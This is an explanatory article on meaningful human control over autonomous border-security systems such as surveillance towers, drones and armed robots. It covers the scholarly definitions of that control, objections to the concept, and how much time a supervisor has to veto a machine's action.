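# Meaningful human control over autonomous border-security systems

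## What an automated border patrol does, and where people stand in it

A border patrol watches the stretches of a border between official crossing points, looks for people and goods crossing without permission, and sends someone to intercept them. Guards long did this on foot, on horseback and in vehicles, later with the help of cameras and buried sensors. Several states now give parts of the job to drones, driverless ground vehicles and towers with software that detects people, and in a few places they also use guns on remotely operated mounts. Two borders come up often. On the US–Mexico border, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency of the US Border Patrol, buys hundreds of surveillance towers. On the line between Israel and Gaza, the Israeli army has used an armed robot since about 2021.

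In an automated border patrol, a few people supervise many machines. Engineers, lawyers and diplomats have long argued over whether those people control the machines or are merely present. The standard is called *meaningful human control*, and it requires that people have enough knowledge, time, means and authority to determine what a system does and to answer for it. Applying it to a border requires knowing which parts of a patrol machines have taken over and which parts people still do.

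### One crossing, with and without machines

A border patrol's work is a series of steps. A person or a machine has to detect movement, classify it (a person, a cow, a truck), alert the people on duty, dispatch a response, identify who has crossed and what they are doing, warn them or use force if necessary, and review the event.

Guards can do all of this with very little equipment. The duties that USAJOBS, the US government's recruitment site, lists for Border Patrol agents include watching from hidden positions, with infrared scopes at night, following tracks, and questioning and arresting the people they find. One agent may go through most of the chain in a few minutes without thinking of it as separate steps. *Texas National Guard Drone Teams Support Border Partners, Strengthen Guard Readiness* (Sherman, 2026) describes a night search near Brownsville that followed this older arrangement,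 with a drone added. A homeowner reported two people moving through thick brush by the Rio Grande. Agents searched on foot, found nobody and were close to giving up when they asked the Texas National Guard for a drone. A soldier and an airman flew it over the riverbank and watched its thermal picture on a tablet, but they did not find the two people either. The drone let them search the ground faster, but people made every judgement, including the homeowner's initial one that there was something to look for.

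With an autonomous tower on the same riverbank, software makes that first judgement. Radar picks up movement, the camera turns towards it automatically, and an algorithm classifies the image. According to a CBP privacy analysis quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the system can tell a human from an animal or a vehicle "without operator intervention". Agents learn of the movement only when the tower sends operators a location and pictures "for adjudication and response".

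Software filters what reaches the agent. Anduril, the US defence company that builds many of the towers, uses software that switches on a tower's radio only when it has found something relevant, FedScoop reported. GDIT, a rival supplier, puts enough computing power on its new tower to recognise images on the spot, so full video need not travel to human monitors, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*. An agent can therefore reject a false alarm, such as a cow mistaken for a person, but cannot tell from the alerts alone when the software has missed a person by classifying them as an animal.

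The categories are also getting more specific. Washington Technology quoted Mike Wagner, a GDIT vice president, as saying that the models learn to distinguish between a person, a person with a long rifle, and a person whose backpack may hold contraband. The last category is closer to a guess about what someone is doing, and the software makes it before any agent has looked.

Dispatch is still mostly a human decision, but that may soon change. *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026) describes procurement records from November 2026 in which the Border Patrol explores drones that would launch from docking stations when a tower or sensor raises an alert. The drones would be in the air within five minutes, with a goal of three. They would follow several targets at once and send live video to agents in the field, then return to recharge. CBP has not decided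 to buy any.

A ground robot might arrive next. The Record, citing EFF's research, reported that CBP is testing four-legged robots, some autonomous and some remote-controlled, for stretches that are hard to reach. These robots can give a closer view than a tower, but agents do the questioning and arresting at the US border. The Israeli army's robot on the Gaza border, the Jaguar, carries a loudspeaker and a machine gun, so its operators can give a warning or open fire from a distance.

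The final step is review. The US towers store each detection as a separate event, which staff can replay "for further investigation or dismissal", according to CBP's privacy analysis. If the archive contains only these events, a reviewer, like the agent on duty, will not see anything the towers failed to detect.

Makers often write that a tower "identifies" people, which can be confusing because they mean that it recognises a shape as a person. Anduril's chief revenue officer, Matt Steckman, told FedScoop that the system tracks objects and activity and does not recognise faces. Finding out who someone is, whether a smuggler, a farm worker or a person seeking asylum, is a separate, later job.

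### Four kinds of machine

Most of what the public can learn about these systems comes from the firms that sell them and the agencies that buy them. Their statements are poor evidence of how well the systems work.

**Fixed sensor towers** are the most established kind. Anduril (2024) announced the 300th of its Autonomous Surveillance Towers for CBP and wrote that they detect, identify and track objects autonomously. According to company figures in Defense Advancement's *Autonomous Surveillance Tower System Developed for U.S. Customs & Border Protection*, a newer 80-foot model can follow objects up to 7.5 miles away, but autonomously only to somewhat more than five. Beyond that, a person presumably has to recognise them. The model passed CBP's acceptance test in November 2024. HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry* reports that Anduril then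 put more engineers on the tower's long-range autonomy, so the feature was evidently still in development when CBP accepted the tower.

**Drones** in daily use are mostly flying cameras with a human pilot. The National Guard's *Securing The Southern Border* shows US soldiers operating one model, the Skydio X10D, near the Rio Grande in July 2026 to look for people crossing. That month Frontex (2026), the European Union's border agency, finished a trial with the Italian Coast Guard in which two larger drones flew from a patrol ship and gave its crew a live picture far beyond the view from the deck. The bolder claims are about the future. Latvia has sent teams to its Russian border to shoot down stray drones, and C4ISRNET's *Latvia sends mobile intercept units to Russian border* (2026) reports that Major Modris Kairišs imagines fully automatic interceptors waiting in launch canisters along the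 border to target other drones.

**Ground vehicles** have a harder task because they must deal with holes and rocks. According to the army's own account, IDF's *‘Jaguar’* (2021), the robot drives itself to a set destination, steers round obstacles and recharges itself, while observers and commanders keep "full operational control". Elbit Systems, another Israeli firm, advertises "semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes" in *Border Patrol Vehicles*, a phrase that leaves open whether full autonomy covers driving, watching or something more. The US company Foundation has made a more speculative pitch, for humanoid robots that would carry out border surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CBP, has announced no such programme, according to Abdullahi's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border*.

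**Armed stations** are guns or launchers on a fixed mount, with cameras for aiming. Israel put one at a checkpoint in the West Bank city of Hebron in 2022, able to fire stun grenades, sponge-tipped bullets and tear gas, according to the OECD incident database entry *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022). The entry also states that the system tracks and fires at targets autonomously, but an AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence for such a serious claim.

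The systems are sorted only loosely by physical form, since a Jaguar is both a ground vehicle and a gun mount. Human control over it depends on which of its functions a person has to perform.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about automated systems use three phrases to describe the human's role. A *human in the loop* has to approve a step before the machine can take it. A *human on the loop* watches while the machine acts by itself, and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can stop it in time.

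News reports and sales material tend to attach one of these labels to a whole system, even when human control differs between its functions. The Jaguar drives itself, but the army left the firing "purely manual", according to The EurAsian Times, and Shephard's *Jaguar prowls into action* places control of the gun at a remote command post. People are therefore on the loop for the driving and in the loop for the shooting. The label "semi-autonomous" is accurate but doesn't show which of these functions is automated.

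In a hypothetical patrol, people could have a different role at each stage. A tower scans a valley and discards whatever its software classifies as cattle. Nobody sees what it discards, so people are out of the loop for detection. When the tower detects a person, a drone launches automatically. An operator watches on a screen and can call the drone back, so a human is on the loop for dispatch. An armed robot drives to the spot but cannot fire until an officer approves the shot, so a human is in the loop for the use of force. The agency could truthfully say that a human makes every decision to use force, even though no human decided whom the robot would approach.

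In Rahman's account of the US programme, agents make the final decision about what a tower has detected, which puts them in the loop between alert and response. But CBP told contractors in January 2024 that, if its plans worked out, operators "would need only to periodically monitor the system for accountability and compliance", according to The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024). Someone who checks a system now and then is not approving its steps, and may well not be there to stop one.

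People's role can also change without any change to the machine. When Israel Aerospace Industries unveiled the REX MKII, an armed patrol robot, its executive Rani Avni said that making the weapon itself autonomous was possible but was "a decision of the user", and that neither the system nor its users were mature enough yet. Israel Hayom's *IAI unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders* (2021) added that the company was not offering the capability to customers. States broadly use the term *autonomous weapon system* for a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though they dispute the exact wording. On Avni's account, a choice by its maker and its buyers keeps the REX out of that class.

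Some would fix the choice in rules based on the robot's task rather than on whether it is labeled autonomous. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* would forbid CBP's mobile robots to apply any force to a person, from firearms to pepper spray to a blow from a mechanical limb. It would also bar them from stopping vehicles, whether an officer fully controls the robot or it runs autonomously.

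### Automation, autonomy and remote control

A machine can act by itself in a very simple way, as in *automation*, where a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. For more than twenty years, US planners hoped that buried ground sensors would turn a camera toward wherever the ground shook, whether a deer or a person had caused it, but "the technology never seemed to work", Dave Maass of EFF told The Markup.

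*Autonomy* adds interpretation by software. Anduril's towers point the camera too, but their software also identifies what is in the picture and determines whether to keep following it, so what happens next depends on a judgement that no person made at the time. Under *remote control*, a person still operates the machine, only from a distance. The airman who flew the drone over the Rio Grande was still its pilot, and a person at the controls of a remote gun still fires it.

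Many machines switch between these modes. An operator can drive the REX MKII by hand from a tablet, or leave it to move and keep watch on its own. Even careful reporting uses the terms loosely. The Markup counted one "autonomous" component among the twelve that CBP's command and control engineering centre uses, and calculated that nine would be "automated" once the agency reached its goal. CBP is clearly moving toward more automation, but a sensor that trips a switch needs very different supervision from software that decides who looks suspicious.

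### Why agencies automate

Officials most readily justify using robots by pointing to the danger guards face. Lieutenant Colonel Nathan Kuperstein, of the Israeli army's land technology division, said in the IDF article that the Jaguar reduces soldiers' "friction with the enemy" and prevents risks to life. DHS makes a milder argument, citing heat and rough ground. Brenda Long, who managed its robot-dog programme, said in DT Next's *Quadrupedal robot dogs on its southern border* that the southern border "can be an inhospitable place for man and beast", and that a machine may do well there for that reason.

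Santana (2026), in *Trump’s $46 billion ‘smart wall’ with Mexico bets on AI and scale*, reported that the United States plans no wall along roughly 535 miles of the border, where the terrain is itself a barrier, and will rely on ground sensors and towers instead. People are bad at watching such long, empty stretches. In 2006 the governor of Texas spent $5 million on cameras that streamed the border to the internet and invited the public to watch. Washington Technology reported that visits fell steadily over the next three years because there was so little to see. Professionals do better but still miss crossings. In its 2024 briefing, CBP listed missed crossings among its main shortcomings and linked them to agents’ long shifts in front of screens.

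Staffing is probably the strongest motive for automation. Conventional cameras and sensors need people to review what they collect, and several reports by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that DHS had not hired enough people to keep up with its equipment. CBP argued in 2022 that buying more technology without AI would raise the number of people it needed around the clock, and that autonomous systems should lower it. In Israel, Jaguars were expected to take over routine patrols and free a battalion from guarding the Gaza barrier, though *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?*, in The National Interest, qualified this with "supposedly".

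This is a fairly persuasive case for automating surveillance, but a weaker case that doing so gives a state more control over its border. Washington Technology cited a 2020 study by the research organisation RAND in which towers at some locations made arrests harder because people went out of their way to avoid them. Maass found that CBP, in its briefings to industry, had described the same problems for thirty years and proposed surveillance as the solution each time.

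The staffing argument also affects human control. CBP wants surveillance to run by itself so that more agents can go into the field to apprehend, transport and detain people. Each agent moved from monitoring to the field leaves one fewer person to check what the towers send, while the agency is adding towers.

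## What makes human control meaningful

A border agency could assign a person to every screen and still have nobody in control of the machines, for instance if the images arrive too late to act on. Campaigners, military analysts and philosophers have tried for more than a decade to define what human control requires besides a person's presence. Nearly all of them were considering weapons of war, so their answers need some adapting for border patrols, which mostly watch and rarely shoot.

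### From a promise to a list of requirements

In March 2013 a British minister told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine was less firm. It described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the doctrine, letting that drone fire based on its own sensor data would be a small technical step, and would be lawful if the system properly applied the law of armed conflict.

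Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, responded with *Killer Robots* (2013), which brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. It argued that the doctrine put the minister's promise in doubt. Someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so on a loose enough reading every weapon is under human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, point to an earlier use of the phrase in a 2001 article on robotic warfare, but credit Article 36 with putting it at the centre of discussion.

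Article 36 set three requirements for each individual attack. The people who plan and carry it out need adequate information about the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why the system proposed a particular target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several targets, but a weapon is no longer under meaningful control if it moves on by itself to further attacks that each need a fresh assessment of the target and its surroundings. Article 36 (2015) later told British members of parliament that control must, at a minimum, be more than a person pressing a button in response to an instruction from a computer.

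In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons, called for commanders to have full awareness of the target area and to be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. It also wanted them to have time to deliberate and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, replied that hardly any army had ever met this standard. Since at least the catapult, soldiers have used weapons without a perfect view of the target or a way to call back the projectile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, started instead from weapons that people already accept. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers and may have only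 seconds to decide, but they still count the pilot as in control. They contrast this with a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. Unlike that person, the pilot judges whether to fire by combining the readings with other knowledge of the weapon, the target and the situation.

From such comparisons they derived three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
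2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

The list does not include a means of aborting. That omission is reasonable for a missile, which cannot be recalled but flies for only seconds or minutes. It is much less reasonable for a sentry robot that patrols for a whole shift while people come and go around it.

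Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, name four elements of meaningful human control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. They wrote for diplomats meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, and Moyes was a managing partner of Article 36. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow another machine or process to intervene in systems that are faster than people. But they don't count a general's order for a whole campaign as meaningful control, because the law requires someone to judge each attack.

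### Tracking and tracing

These lists cover what people need more fully than why having it amounts to control. To explain why, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built on a theory from the philosophy of free will. Its authors, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot step outside to help someone in the street fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine, its operators and the organisation around them as one such process, and set two necessary conditions for meaningful control over it.

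The first is *tracking*. The system must be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate a person from the result. Their test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would happen if things were different. Applied to a tower that looks for armed people, it has two halves:

- if a person in view were armed, the tower would classify them as armed;
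- if the person were not armed, it would not.

Both must hold across a wide range of situations, including ones not covered in testing. The system must also act on the facts as the relevant people's reasons require, and change its behavior if those reasons change.

A system can score well without tracking anything relevant. The two philosophers describe an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. A border model trained to detect rifles could go wrong in the same way if most of the armed people in its training images were walking at night.

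The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be at the controls when harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to make responsible choices when they crash, but the responsibility traces back to their decision to drink before driving.

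Tracing can fail even when nobody misuses the machine. Suppose a tower maker's engineers know that their software often misses people who crawl, but consider the agency responsible for its use. The agency's commander accepts responsibility for the patrol but has had little training on the software and trusts it too much. No single person both understands the software's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

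According to their theory, a system can be under meaningful human control because it follows the reasons of designers or lawmakers, even when it does not follow those of its operator. An action can also be under meaningful control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon on an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty for that reason.

This leaves open whose reasons a border system should follow. An agency wants interceptions, the law may require helping people in distress, and an operator may simply distrust certain travellers. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to clear up an ambiguity in the account. According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, his position is that a system has to track the reasons that really count for or against an action, not just whatever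 moves the person in charge. On this reading, a tower that faithfully reproduced its operators' prejudices would not meet the requirement. The unlawful commander's weapon would seem not to meet it either, contrary to the original theory.

If good reasons apply equally to everyone, a machine's following them does not show who controls it. Baum and colleagues try to solve this by tying reasons to roles. A supervisor has reasons to make time for students that a stranger does not have, and a patrol commander likewise has reasons that come with the post. This approach seems right, though it works only where an agency has spelled out what the post demands.

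### Control that varies with the weapon and the place

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who wrote their 2019 report for ICRAC, think that the search for one formula was itself a mistake. They give human control three jobs. People must act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, there must be someone to hold responsible, and a moral agent must make any decision that affects a person's life, body or property. How closely people have to be involved to do these jobs depends on the weapon and where it operates. Their scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, has five levels:

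1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and Level 5 is never acceptable. States could agree on exceptions to the default, written as if-then rules that take account of what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 may be enough for a system such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Level 3 may be enough where a person confirms that no civilians are present. A weapon that loiters, learns or moves in a swarm is harder to predict, so it needs more human control.

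These exceptions hardly apply to an armed border post, because its likely targets are people, and most people who cross a border without permission are civilians. Read literally, the scheme would require a human to choose every target of a border gun, and pressing a button to approve the software's choice would not be enough. The scheme does not cover unarmed towers and drones, for which looser control is easier to defend.

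In September 2026, Baum and colleagues extended the idea of tracking to AI agents that carry out long series of small actions. They distinguish *proximal* reasons, which concern the action at hand, from *distal* ones, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. Their example is an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense because the slot is taken or the topic is minor, but over a week most of the people it turns down are students, whom the head is committed to supervising.

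A patrol could drift in the same way if its software always sent the drone to the nearest alert. Each dispatch would be sensible, but after a month the drone might have hardly visited the remote stretch where people are most likely to collapse from heat. An operator who approved every flight might never notice. Baum and colleagues propose that the people in charge write down in advance the system's purposes, its limits, the considerations it must weigh and the events that require it to call a human, then revise all this after inspecting what the system did. They present this as a complement to intervention during operation, which is still needed when one of those events occurs.

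### Five conditions

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) drew on two earlier reviews to name four elements that existing definitions share: operators have training and clear information; they have a way to intervene and enough time to understand and decide; the system is well tested and predictable; and an accountability framework covers the system's whole life.

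For a border patrol, it helps to divide these conditions slightly differently. Time and means should be separate, because a supervisor can easily have one without the other. Predictability can go under knowledge, since it mainly helps a supervisor foresee what the machine will do. Authority has to be added, which makes five conditions.

| Condition | What people need | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know what the machine has detected, what it is about to do and where it tends to fail | Article 36; Horowitz and Scharre; Roff and Moyes; Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
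| Time | To be able to understand the situation and decide before the machine acts | Roff and Moyes; Hepworth and colleagues, in their summary of other definitions; ICRAC |
| Means to intervene | A working way to stop or redirect the machine | Roff and Moyes; ICRAC |
| Authority to refuse | The right to say no, and to have the refusal take effect | Amoroso and Tamburrini; indirectly Article 36 |
| Answerability | Someone who understands the system and accepts that they must answer for it | All of them, most exactly Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |

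Authority has the least support. Amoroso and Tamburrini come closest to supporting it, by demanding that people keep an exclusive power to approve or veto. Article 36 wrote in a footnote about the laws of war that choosing to comply with a rule has value only if one is free to choose otherwise. It is a small inference from this that a guard who faces punishment for every refusal is not really choosing when they approve.

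One person need not meet all the conditions. Horowitz and Scharre allow a pilot to rely on the lawyers and planners who picked the target. But the same person must meet some of them together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the same person to have the necessary understanding and also accept responsibility, and a stop button is of little use if the operator beside it needs permission from an officer elsewhere who does not respond.

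*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted score in which a high mark on one condition can make up for a low mark on another. The weights are 0.25 for understanding the system, 0.25 for predicting it, 0.30 for overriding it, 0.10 for having time to intervene and 0.10 for auditing its decisions. They are explicitly illustrative, and no published survey supports a particular set. If the weighted scores were simply added up, a system with full marks for everything except time, where it gets zero, would score 0.90, although nobody would have time to use the override. It seems better to require a minimum score on each condition, regardless of the scores on the others.

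### Three cases

The cases below are invented, as are the numbers in them.

A gun on a border tower tracks a figure and needs a guard's approval before each shot. The guard has a minute to decide, a button to refuse and the right to use it, and regulations name him as responsible. But the image is so blurred that he can't tell whether the figure is a man with a rifle or a woman with a walking stick.

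The guard is fully in the loop and meets Article 36's demand for a positive action, but he lacks knowledge. He is much like the person with the light bulb, and it would be unfair to hold him responsible for a mistake he had no way to see. The fighter pilot also has only machine-made information, so such information is not a problem in itself. But the pilot knows a good deal about what the readings mean, while the guard does not know what the smear is.

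The operator could refuse to approve a shot whenever the image is unclear. If the agency backs him, the arrangement is safe, though the gun will rarely fire. If it expects him to approve unless he can show that the figure is harmless, the software in effect determines whether the gun fires. Human control therefore depends about as much on the agency's rule for unclear images as on the camera.

A commander might study an area, fence it off, close it to the public, put up signs, set a robot to fire on anyone inside between midnight and dawn, and go home. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, call this kind of arrangement "boxed autonomy" because people set the targets, the period and the boundaries, and the machine operates on its own within those limits. The commander's knowledge was good when she left, she had full authority and days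 to plan, and she is clearly responsible for the result.

The commander's fence can help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can keep a limited machine under control by simplifying its surroundings, for example by building separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. But Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the grounds for activating such a weapon may lapse if civilians later enter the fenced area, when the commander has neither the time nor the means to intervene. This is a real possibility on a border, where people crossing without permission climb fences, and the robot would confront a child or an injured farmer as well as a smuggler.

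If the robot only films, human control before and after it operates may be enough, because a person can usually correct a mistaken recording the next morning.

A supervisor might oversee twenty robots that patrol, follow people and can fire tear gas by themselves. She has a button that immediately stops any of them, and written instructions from her superiors to use it whenever she has doubts. This arrangement would satisfy a rule that required only a means of stopping the machine. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* quotes a clause of the EU's AI Act that requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to halt them with a "stop" button or something similar.

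Suppose that the operator needs 15 seconds to understand one robot's picture, and five minutes to check every robot once. If a robot's screen shows that it is about to fire only ten seconds beforehand, she will probably be looking at another screen. An alarm would direct her to the right one, but she would still have ten seconds for a 15-second judgement. She could press the stop button at every alarm without looking. This would prevent harm, but she would be responding to a signal without judgement, as in the light bulb example.

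The operator has means and authority but lacks time, and therefore also lacks knowledge. Better displays or fewer robots might give her both time and knowledge. This case is harder to spot than the other two because all the equipment works. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that this sort of supervision can become perfunctory while the people involved still believe they are in control.

### Objections to the idea

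The phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague for law. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in 2014 that people were using it variously for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. Horowitz and Scharre feared that it would become an empty platitude or, worse, lead to flawed policy once diplomats had written it into their texts. Braga de Sousa's 2025 master's thesis in law, *Unpacking the Notion of "Meaningful Human Control"*, still found no universally accepted definition. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the CCW's expert group has moved on to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is hardly more precise.

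Roff and Moyes reply that critics misread the word "meaningful", which stands in for the kind of control that states still have to specify. Vague terms are also normal in this area of law. For example, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but Article 36 observes that nobody can say exactly when harm becomes excessive.

This argument supports "meaningful human control" better as a heading for negotiations than as a rule. A treaty that required such control without defining it would let every state certify its own weapons. The five conditions are less open to this problem because an agency can set numerical limits for most of them, such as the minimum image quality at which a guard may approve a shot. Someone still has to choose those limits, and Roff and Moyes acknowledge that such choices are political.

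Some argue that human control in design and planning is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this argument by Mark Roorda, a military lawyer. He argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and that they are clearly to blame if they use it elsewhere. He concludes that a human is in control in both cases, even if nobody is present at the attack.

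Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the machine to work out the rest, as armies already do with subordinates. Constant control needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy. Hepworth and colleagues also doubt that there is a responsibility gap, because deployment always follows from a chain of human decisions.

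Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can control something without being near it or acting at the last moment, but they doubt that procedures alone produce commanders who understand their machines. Before deploying one, a general would have to weigh, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to obey the law in that particular place, the chance that an enemy has tampered with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once. A rule that assigns responsibility does not give commanders this understanding. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Amoroso and Tamburrini in their 2019 report, has likewise said that control in this "wider loop" does not adequately capture what the law of armed conflict requires.

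Even the case for command relies on some control during the mission. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to surgery. Its commander tells it to report back if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to notify him if a detour adds more than 5 percent to the journey. These orders are useful only if a human receives the message and has time to answer. The military reasons for operating without that human are weaker on most borders in peacetime, where a patrol can usually wait while a person looks. Planning therefore provides much of the human control, and may provide nearly all of it for cameras. But it is not enough for the use of force against people, because the planner cannot know who will turn up.

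One argument against requiring human control is that a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people should not be held back. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a similar argument about weapons. Soldiers break the laws of war out of fear, anger and frustration, which robots don't feel. If a robot sentry wrongly shot fewer people than human guards do, requiring a human check could lead to more deaths.

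Sharkey answered that nothing in foreseeable robotics supported the premise. It would be unwise to rest the case on that, given how fast AI has improved since. A better reply is that the choice is seldom between a machine alone and a person alone, because a person can also check the machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that learning systems make strange mistakes that a human would easily catch.

Human review can reduce or increase a system's errors. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 people as threats or as harmless and is wrong about 10 of them. A supervisor reviews every classification and corrects 6 of the 10 errors. If she also wrongly reverses 1 in 100 of the 990 correct classifications, she adds about 10 new errors, and the total rises from 10 to about 14. The objection is right about a supervisor like this. But if she can only veto force and never order it, her mistakes will let some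 dangerous people through but cannot cause a harmless person to be shot. Anyone arguing from error rates should therefore specify which errors they are counting. Such an argument supports a human veto over force much better than it supports human involvement in every classification.

A low error rate in testing also has to hold in real use. The husky classifier was very accurate until the background changed, and people who want to cross a border have good reason to look for conditions that make the software fail.

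Some arguments for human control do not depend on error rates. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people facing an autonomous weapon lose any chance to appeal to the humanity they share with the person on the other side. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will not find this persuasive, and may ask why a victim should prefer to die by a human decision. The need for someone to answer for mistakes is harder to dismiss. Even a very good machine will sometimes shoot the wrong person, and the family will want someone who can explain why the agency trusted the machine there and who has the power to change what it does next.

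## When the power to stop a machine is real control

A supervisor in the loop has the power of *approval*, so the machine takes no step until she says yes. A supervisor on the loop has only a *veto*, so the machine takes the step unless she says no. While she is alert and well informed, the difference between the two powers matters little, because the machine does what she wants either way. It matters a great deal when she is watching another screen or cannot make up her mind, because the machine then does nothing if it needs her approval but goes ahead if she has only a veto.

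### What happens when nobody answers

The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains this difference. Its author, John Hawley, is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on the Patriot goes back more than 35 years. The crew, radar and missiles can be the same in both modes, but an operator who freezes prevents a shot in semi-automatic mode and allows one in automatic mode.

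Suppose the software on a border gun proposes to fire 200 times in a year, at 20 attackers and 180 harmless people. The guard judges correctly whenever he is paying attention, but he misses one proposal in 20. On average, the ten he misses involve one attacker and nine harmless people. If the gun needs his approval to fire, his lapses leave one attack unanswered, but if it fires unless he vetoes, it fires at nine harmless people.

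If the proportions were reversed, with 180 incoming rockets and 20 friendly aircraft, requiring approval would let nine rockets through to spare one aircraft, and a veto would look much better. The right default therefore depends on what usually approaches and how much harm doing nothing would cause. At most borders, civilians usually approach, and doing nothing lets someone cross, but a patrol may still find them later.

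The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a poor guide to what a weapon does when its operator does nothing. In February 2021, the war-studies scholar Ingvild Bode published two accounts of the same Patriot accidents with different co-authors. Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, wrote that humans were clearly "in the loop". Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, wrote that humans are "on the loop" whenever the Patriot is in automatic mode. Bode and Watts also use "on the loop" for any weapon whose software picks the target and then needs a person's approval, although such a weapon doesn't fire if nobody responds. A lawmaker or a buyer would learn more by asking the maker what happens when the operator doesn't act.

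### The veto window

A veto is worth having only if there is time to use it. The *veto window* is the time between the moment a supervisor can know what a machine is about to do and the last moment anyone can stop it. When a target is approaching, the window can be no longer than this:

time available = distance ÷ speed − processing delay − link delay

Within that time the supervisor has to notice the alert, orient herself (which machine is it, and what else is nearby?), judge whether the machine is right, and act:

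time needed = notice + orient + judge + act

She has a real veto only if the time available exceeds the time needed.

In an illustrative case, radar detects a drone 1,000 m from a border post, flying towards it at 20 m/s, so the drone will arrive in 50 seconds. The software takes 5 seconds to classify it, and the link takes 4 seconds to carry the picture to the supervisor and her command back to the gun, which leaves her 41 seconds. She needs 27 seconds (5 to notice the alert, 10 to orient herself, 10 to judge and 2 to act), so she has 14 to spare. If the radar had detected the drone at 600 m, she would have had only 21 seconds, which is too few. The shortest workable detection distance is the drone's speed multiplied by the sum of the delays and the time she needs, here 20 m/s × 36 s, or 720 m.

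A person walking towards the same post at 1.4 m/s takes about 12 minutes to cover the 1,000 m, so the 9 seconds of delay hardly matter. The shortest workable distance falls to about 50 m. In 12 minutes the supervisor can speak to the person over a loudspeaker, send a drone for a closer look and consult a colleague.

These are upper limits, because the supervisor's window closes when the gun fires, and the designer may have set the machine to fire long before the target arrives. If it fires three seconds after the software classifies its target, a supervisor whose link has a four-second round trip cannot stop it, whether the target is a drone or a person on foot.

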